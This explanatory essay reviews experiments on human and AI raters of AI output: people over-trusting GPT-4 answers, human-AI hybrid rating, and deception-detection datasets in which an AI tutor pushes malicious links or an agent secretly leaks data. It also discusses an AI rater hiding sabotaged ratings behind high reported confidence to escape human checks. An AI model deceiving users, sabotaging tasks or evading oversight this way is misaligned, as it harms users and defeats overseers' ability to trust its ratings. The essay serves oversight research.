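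However, this comparison was unplanned, and another result suggests that the arguments mainly made people more doubtful in general. People's shift towards GPT-3.5's answer was equivalent to moving from 50% to 83% without the arguments, and from 50% to 74% with them. The arguments did not make people significantly more selective about moving towards right answers rather than wrong ones. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities (p = 0.006), probably because they had less confidence in a model that was usually right.

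### Twenty minutes of research on GPT-4's answers

In the second experiment, people had more time and could check the model's claims. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, each of whom answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered the same topics as in the first experiment, and people could not answer them by searching for the exact wording. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

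GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also saw six questions that GPT-4 suggested researching to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of the word that differed between the two options.

Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 36 out of 48, or 75%. People who saw only GPT-4's answer averaged 74%, and those who also saw its research questions averaged 73%. The difference was not significant, and the experiment was large enough that the research questions are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point, at least on these 48 problems. They also did not significantly change accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong. Both groups spent hours on research but were slightly less accurate than if they had accepted every answer, because they rejected right answers more often than they corrected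 wrong ones.

One likely reason is that the suggested research was poor. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter version published at the AI conference AAAI, experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong. They thought that only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer, and only 55% of the ones GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A misunderstanding that leads a model to the wrong answer may also lead it to suggest unhelpful research.

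Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI output, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Recchia and colleagues added this group outside the randomized experiment, and ten people are too few for firm conclusions. Still, the pattern suggests that GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

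Ratings from people who haven't seen the AI's answer also give a developer more information. If a person who is right 73% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time make independent errors, they will agree on about 62% of two-option questions, and 89% of those shared answers will be right. Agreement is weaker evidence when the person has seen the AI's answer, because they may have deferred to it.

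### How research raised confidence in wrong answers

Reading GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it, and their own research then made them even more confident. On average, this happened even when GPT-4 was wrong, and even in the second wave of 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research had some value.

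Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer about a surgical case can contain many true statements about the patient's condition. Someone who expects the AI to be right may look up those statements, find them true, and become more confident in the AI's conclusion, even though they would be true whether or not the conclusion was right.

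Participants' comments fit this account. One researched all of GPT-4's suggested questions, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer", and decided the AI must be correct. Another could not settle a legal question and leaned towards GPT-4's answer because the AI was usually right. The second participant simply deferred to the AI, which is easy to confuse with the first participant's reasoning.

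Someone who researches a wrong answer and finds no error can reasonably become more confident in it, since finding no error is some evidence that there is none. But across many wrong answers, an unbiased researcher's average confidence should fall. Suppose that 20 minutes of research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts 75% confident that an answer is right should rise to 83% after finding no error and drop to 0% after finding one. Averaged over all wrong answers, their confidence would fall from 75% to 50%.

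The average rise in the experiment therefore suggests that people gave too much weight to supporting information. They may also have found misleading sources. This is plausible for difficult legal questions, and such sources could be why GPT-4 made the same mistakes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show some people the right answer to a question and others the wrong one, presenting both as the AI's answer. If research made each group more confident in the answer it had seen, misleading sources could not be the whole explanation.

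The result also suggests that evidence may help raters less when they have already seen the AI's verdict. Recchia and colleagues' participants could find as much evidence as they liked, but they looked for it after reading a verdict, whereas the Google DeepMind raters saw only quotations. Hiding the verdict may not always prevent this bias, because people can often guess what the AI would answer. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect, and give the example of someone who has to check a powerful model's claim that it is aligned with human values. If the model is good at everything else, the person may already be inclined to believe the claim.

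### Where an earlier gain came from

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an influential earlier study, found that people could easily beat the always-accept rule. Participants chatted with an Anthropic model while answering two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The others were about long stories like those in the debate experiments, with a limit of five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story.

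| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model scored about 18 points higher than its direct answers on both tasks, and about 10 points higher than the best prompting method. Bowman and colleagues thought that tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped.

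Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam questions: people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

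This is indirect evidence, because difficult questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes even if cross-examination helped. The reanalysis also doesn't measure how much of the gain came from what people already knew. A rough calculation suggests that it could have been most of it. The exam questions had four options, so if people guess whenever they don't know, an unaided score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they use the model's answer for all the other questions, then

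gain over the model = share of answers people know × share of those the model gets wrong

If the model was wrong on 43% of the questions people knew, its overall error rate, the gain would be about 18 points, which matches the observed gain. The model probably did better on those questions, since questions people can answer tend to be easier. If it was wrong on 25% of them, the gain would be about 11 points, or 60% of the observed gain.

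This gain shrinks as models learn more of what people know. If the model were wrong on only 5% of the questions people could answer, the gain would be about 2 points. Recchia and colleagues object that the strategy never requires people to judge the model's reasoning, so it would not help them supervise a model that knows everything they do and more.

This explanation does not work for the story questions, because people had no time to read the stories and so couldn't have known the answers beforehand. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants reported asking the model for quotations and searching the story for them. The equally large gain on this task may therefore have come from checking the model's answers against the story, which contained the correct answers.

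Other features of the original study make its gains hard to generalize. Bowman and colleagues had only five participants per task, and excluded one from each for scoring far above the others without help. They revealed the right answer after every question, although accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves of the work. They did not claim to have shown that chatting with a model was a reliable form of oversight. On the 84 exam questions where the participants' combined vote was most confident, that vote was right only 81% of the time.

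### Expert judges, stronger forms of help and AI judges

Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple forms of help they tested and provide little evidence about the wider prospects of scalable oversight. Their participants were not experts, who might more easily recognize when a source contradicts the AI. They did not test a debate with several rounds, in which an opponent could point out the evidence that a biased researcher overlooks. Both models date from 2023, and the second experiment contained only 12 wrong answers, all in three specialized fields.

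They recommend that future studies compare any new oversight method with open consultancy. At the time of writing, they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading AI model in which another method had beaten open consultancy.

It is also unclear whether training would remove the bias. In his 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman asked whether human judges have blind spots that persist no matter how often they are corrected, and said there was little good evidence. His team told judges in its debates to keep their confidence near 50% unless one side had made a fully satisfactory case. A similar instruction might have discouraged Recchia and colleagues' participants from treating a lack of contrary evidence as proof. But even with months of practice, the judges in Bowman's debates were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions.

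Theories of how people can verify AI answers also need to allow for such errors. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure in which a person checks one model's answer over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. If people make more mistakes once they believe the answer, error rates measured with neutral evaluators would make the procedure look safer than it is.

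AI judges can also defer too much to a source they are told is an authority. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges tools for checking whether another AI system had completed a task, then added one false note, supposedly from an authority that had already screened the result. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, even though the judges had collected decisive evidence. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never eliminated it.

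## From fact-checking to other rating tasks

Besides checking facts, raters may have to judge answers about long documents, scientific reasoning, or whether an AI agent is secretly doing something its user would object to. Jain and colleagues had improved fact-checking by combining human and AI ratings, and Xu and colleagues tested whether this also works on such tasks. Across eight datasets, the combination was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone.

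### Nine datasets and one AI model

Xu and colleagues took 1,886 questions from nine datasets, three of which test whether people and AI can recognize deception. In these three, the rater reads a transcript and says whether the AI assistant's behavior is suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor may be trying to make the user click a suspicious link or run unknown code. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent carries out an office task and may also pursue a harmful one, such as leaking sensitive information. In Web of Lies, the assistant may be defending a wrong answer to a factual question.

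The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. It answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Xu and colleagues used its most common answer and averaged the confidence across the runs that gave that answer. They set the confidence thresholds on 40% of the questions and measured accuracy on the other 60%. This avoids a weakness of the fact-checking study, which used the same sentences for both.

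The human answers came from 420 people on Prolific, and the results below use the majority vote of three people per question. They could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely entirely on AI. The "humans alone" may therefore have repeated some AI mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of combining their answers with GPT-5-mini's.

| Task | Test items | Humans | AI | Hybrid | Perfect routing |
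|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions that need web searches) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| BIG-Bench (mostly reasoning puzzles) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
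| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| All eight | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |

The hybrid in the table used the human answer only when the humans' confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another. People therefore need to answer only the questions where the AI's confidence is below its threshold. A simpler rule based only on the AI's confidence reached 69.2%. "Perfect routing" is the accuracy of a hypothetical system that picks the right answer whenever either the humans or the AI gave it.

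The ninth dataset, SimpleQA Verified, consists of short factual questions. Xu and colleagues left it out of the hybrid because GPT-5-mini was already right on 98.3% of its test questions, compared with 81.7% for people.

The AI's 19-point lead over humans is partly because Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI does much better than ordinary people. GPT-5-mini may also have seen some of these public questions in training, which could inflate the lead. People could contribute more on other tasks, or if the raters were experts.

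### How much perfect routing could gain

On FACTS Search, hybridization improved accuracy, but even perfect routing could have added only a little. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 24 of the 180 questions, and the human majority was right on 11 of those, so perfect routing would gain 6.1 percentage points (11/180). The actual hybrid gained 3 questions, or 1.7 points, about 27% of what was possible. That is close to the 1.6 points hybridization added in the fact-checking study, but three questions are weak evidence that the result carries over.

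Of the 952 questions, people got 85 (8.9%) right that the AI got wrong. The hybrid used the human answer on only 9 of these. Its net gain was 4 questions, so it must also have replaced about 5 right AI answers with wrong human ones. Gaining 9 and losing 5 could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues had planned their experiment for an effect as large as the one in the fact-checking study, and they acknowledge that it was far too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points.

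Of the 4 questions gained, 3 were in FACTS Search. The other was in GPQA Diamond, where the right answer was always the first option on the screen, so anyone who noticed could have answered correctly without knowing any science.

The figure of 85 also overstates how often people knew something the AI did not, because some of their right answers were lucky guesses. SHADE-Arena has the largest gap between the AI alone and perfect routing, at 21.9 points, and Xu and colleagues consider it a great opportunity for complementarity. The AI was wrong on 27 of the 64 transcripts, and people were right on 14 of those. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would have been right on about 13 or 14. When people and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 24 times and people 14 times.

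Neither did well on SHADE-Arena. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini was right on 63 of the full set of 106 transcripts. Answering "suspicious" every time would have been right on 71, the number that were deceptive.

The labels may be part of the problem. Xu and colleagues labeled a transcript deceptive if the agent completed both its assigned task and the hidden one, and innocent if it completed only the assigned one. An agent that attempted sabotage but failed would count as innocent, and a rater who spotted the attempt would be marked wrong.

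### Why the AI's confidence was a poor guide

Xu and colleagues give three explanations for the small gain. The AI was much more accurate on average, many of the questions it got wrong were also hard for people, and its confidence did not identify the exceptions. The averages below show why a confidence threshold could do little to find them.

| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
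|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only the humans | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

GPT-5-mini was least confident on questions that nobody got right. A low confidence threshold therefore sends people mostly questions they can't answer either, while a higher one also sends them many that the AI got right. Even if Xu and colleagues had used the test answers to pick the best threshold, accuracy would have risen only to 69.5%.

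In the fact-checking study, people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI where its confidence was low. On these tasks, people did slightly worse than the AI even where its confidence was lowest. FACTS Search was again an exception. On the 20 FACTS Search test questions where the AI was least confident, the human majority was right on 9 and the AI on 6.

Confidence didn't help identify right answers on the three deception datasets taken together. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 50% of the time, no matter how Xu and colleagues measured confidence. Recalibrating can't fix this, because it changes the scores without separating right answers from wrong ones.

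They suggest using the type of question instead. In FACTS Search, people corrected the AI on simple questions, such as which was the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced, while the AI was better at questions that combine several facts. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when a tutor was steering a conversation towards someone's email address, and the AI detected suspicious links. A developer could send each kind of transcript to people or to the AI, depending on which judges it better.

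The idea is plausible but rests on very few cases. In the Hidden Agenda test set, people and the AI disagreed on only 13 of the 60 transcripts. People were right on 7 of these and the AI on 6. Xu and colleagues found the pattern by reading cases whose answers they knew, so testing the rule would require new transcripts. They also propose probes, small programs that analyze a model's internal activity and might detect when it is confidently wrong.

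### Two suggested answers, or a list of smaller questions

Xu and colleagues also tried two forms of help on the questions where the AI's confidence was lowest, with new groups of 46 and 59 people:

- **Two suggestions:** GPT-5-mini shows its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.
- **Subtasks:** GPT-5-mini splits the question into about nine smaller ones and answers those it is confident about. The person answers the rest, and GPT-5-mini combines everything into a final answer.

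The table shows how many questions each majority vote got right, calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Items | No help | Two suggestions | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
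| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Web of Lies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| All eight | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

On FACTS Search, people answered almost half of the subtasks, and the majority vote beat both unaided people and the AI alone. A question that combines several facts splits naturally into separate searches. On QuALITY, the larger gain from 6 to 10 is little evidence about human ability, because GPT-5-mini answered nearly every subtask itself and the final score was the same as the AI's alone.

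All 17 answers on the deception datasets were wrong. GPT-5-mini had written subtasks about the topic of each conversation instead of breaking down the question about it. For one tutor who was trying to get the user to click a malicious link, it produced ten subtasks about gardening, including weeds and keeping cats away. None of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people helping had no reason to consider it. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behavior, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

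The two suggestions raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had right:

| What people saw | AI right (46 items) | AI wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance because people gained significantly only when the AI was right. But when the AI's main answer was wrong, people with two suggestions did no worse than unaided people and may have done slightly better, partly because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. People did still follow wrong advice, and chose one of the AI's two suggestions 61% of the time in these cases.

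By the formula from the first section, people with two suggestions beat the AI alone only if

p × 60.9 + (1 − p) × 24.6 > p × 100

which holds when the AI is right less than about 39% of the time. GPT-5-mini was right on 37.7% of these questions, so the help had almost no room to produce complementarity. A more accurate AI would leave none, unless people also became better at using its suggestions.

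Suggestions seemed to help when they gave people something specific to check, such as an event in a long story. But suggestions could also distract people from the right answer. On FACTS Search, the number of right answers by majority vote fell from 9 to 6, although individual accuracy rose slightly. People also tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was right.

Xu and colleagues report that, on individual ratings from these 122 questions, hybrids with either form of help or with none were significantly more accurate than the AI alone. However, the best hybrids led by at most 2 points, and no difference was significant with majority votes.

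### Will people still have something to add?

If AI raters keep improving, developers may ask why they should pay people at all. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that AI could rate other AI systems, but gave three reasons to keep people involved: AI abilities are uneven, people have authority over what counts as human values, and an AI rater might sabotage its ratings.

An AI with uneven abilities can be better than people on average and still fail on things people find easy, such as the simple questions that people got right in FACTS Search. But people's advantage on these questions may be temporary, since the next model could learn to answer them. On SimpleQA Verified, the AI was right 98.3% of the time, so even perfect human corrections could add only 1.7 points. Under this argument, people can remain useful only if developers can find the shrinking share of items on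 which people do better.

Human values look like a more lasting reason. It seems odd to say that an AI knows better than people what they want from a chatbot. Xu and colleagues also argue that value judgments need human grounding, particularly in unfamiliar situations where an AI can't reliably tell what people want.

A reader who replied to Bridgers and colleagues objected that treating people as accurate by definition is convenient for easy problems but fails on hard ones. People give different answers to the same question in different contexts. They may also reject their own answer when asked whether it was good, or prefer the result of a process that involves AI. If every human answer were accurate by definition, both the original answer and the rejection would have to be right.

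For example, a rater might give a flattering answer a high score and later say that chatbots should not flatter people. A developer has to decide which judgment to train on, and neither is right merely because a person made it. The reader added that AI may eventually predict human behavior well in new situations, presumably including what people would say after careful thought.

The objection weakens the case for quick ratings more than the case for human authority. Even if an AI predicts people's considered judgments better than a hurried rater does, those judgments are still the standard for evaluating its predictions. Developers might then need fewer but much more careful ratings, made by people who have time to notice and resolve contradictions in their own views.

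Distrust of AI raters is a reason to use human raters even if people are no more accurate. An AI rater could score 99% in tests and then approve harmful outputs when it mattered. Xu and colleagues point out that AI raters may also share blind spots with the systems they check. A human rater is less likely to fail at the same time as the system and for the same reason.

Hybridization based on confidence gives little protection against sabotage, however. An AI rater could hide a bad rating by reporting high confidence in it, and no person would see the item. Random checks are harder to avoid. If 1% of an AI's ratings are sabotaged, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the person checking recognizes sabotaged ratings only half the time, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 78%. They would also need to raise few false alarms, since wrongly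 disputing 20% of honest ratings would produce about 60 in the same sample.

The SHADE-Arena results give no reason to think untrained people could do this well. Distrust may justify human oversight in principle, but developers would need experts, better tools or more time per item to make it effective.

### Finding gold labels when AI matches experts

Researchers need to know the right answers to tell whether people add anything to an AI's ratings. In the Google DeepMind study, trained fact-checkers were a reasonable source of those answers because they were more skilled than ordinary raters. Once an AI is as accurate as the experts, researchers can no longer tell from a disagreement which one is wrong.

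Let a be the AI's true accuracy and g the accuracy of the gold labels. If there are two possible answers and errors are independent, then

measured accuracy of the AI = a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − g)

Suppose the experts are right 95% of the time and the AI 99%. Scored against the experts' labels, the AI's accuracy is about 94%, lower than the experts' own. It disagrees with the labels on about 6 items in 100, and the label is wrong on roughly 5 of those 6.

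Mistakes of this kind would distort measures of over-reliance. Researchers would classify those 6 items as assistant errors and count raters who followed the assistant as misled, although most of them would be right. Raters who shared the experts' mistakes would seem to be correcting the AI, so a real improvement in ratings could be measured as a decline.

Having several experts label each item helps if their errors are independent, but not if they share a misconception. Researchers can also get labels that don't depend on expert opinion by planting the error themselves, as OpenAI did with bugs in code, or by using cases where the outcome is known. Xu and colleagues knew that some SHADE-Arena agents had carried out sabotage because a test recorded whether the hidden task succeeded. But planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, and the treatment of failed sabotage shows that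 a recorded outcome is not always the right label.

None of these methods gives a clear label for whether an AI's behavior agrees with human values or will have good long-term consequences. Xu and colleagues selected datasets with verifiable answers, which is sensible for an experiment but leaves out the questions on which human authority is supposed to matter most.

### Sampura Research and the search for better judges

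Jain has since left Google DeepMind and co-founded a nonprofit, Sampura Research, to continue this research. According to its job advertisement *Founding Member of Technical Staff*, former members of DeepMind's alignment and human-data teams founded the organization in 2026. It has an initial $11 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, with $7 million for the first year and another $4 million pledged.

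Sampura plans to spend its first six months building better judges. It uses "judge" for any human, AI or hybrid system that assesses whether an AI's behavior, either in a conversation or in a series of agent actions, is correct and aligned. In the debate experiments, a judge was usually a person. The founders accept that AI will match or exceed people on most tasks, but they expect people to have complementary strengths for many years and consider those strengths underused. They also describe trusted humans as a layer of defense whose failures are not correlated with the AI's.

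Sampura Research intends to maintain a public leaderboard that scores judges on a wide range of tasks, and to use it to improve its methods step by step. It says the leaderboard would provide a much-needed systematic measurement of which ways of combining people and AI work. The next stage would be to use the best judges in training, testing and monitoring advanced AI. Later work would help decide what a judge should check for, because even a perfect judge gives bad feedback if its instructions are wrong or incomplete.

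One commenter on the plans asked where the leaderboard's labels would come from. Reasonable people could disagree when judging cultural bias, unsafe interactions with children and dependence on AI companions. The commenter also asked how Sampura would avoid improving its judges against a badly specified measure.

Sampura could keep only cases on which most people agree, but that would remove many of the difficult ones. It could instead measure how well a judge predicts the split in opinions, but a developer still wouldn't know which opinion to train on. Different tasks may need different kinds of scores, and a single overall ranking would hide those differences.

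The commenter's other objection was that better judges might speed up AI development in general as much as they improve safety. Sampura wants its work to help safety specifically, but says its methods must also work on datasets that test general ability. A judge that recognizes correct solutions to science problems can provide feedback for training an AI that is better at science. The commenter agreed that advancing safety and capability at the same rate might still be good overall, but called that a subtler claim than saying the work helps safety specifically.

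Sampura's choice of tasks will affect how strong this objection is. A method that helps people detect sabotage, but does little for science questions, would mainly benefit safety. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the hybrid made its few gains on factual and scientific questions and none on the three deception tasks.
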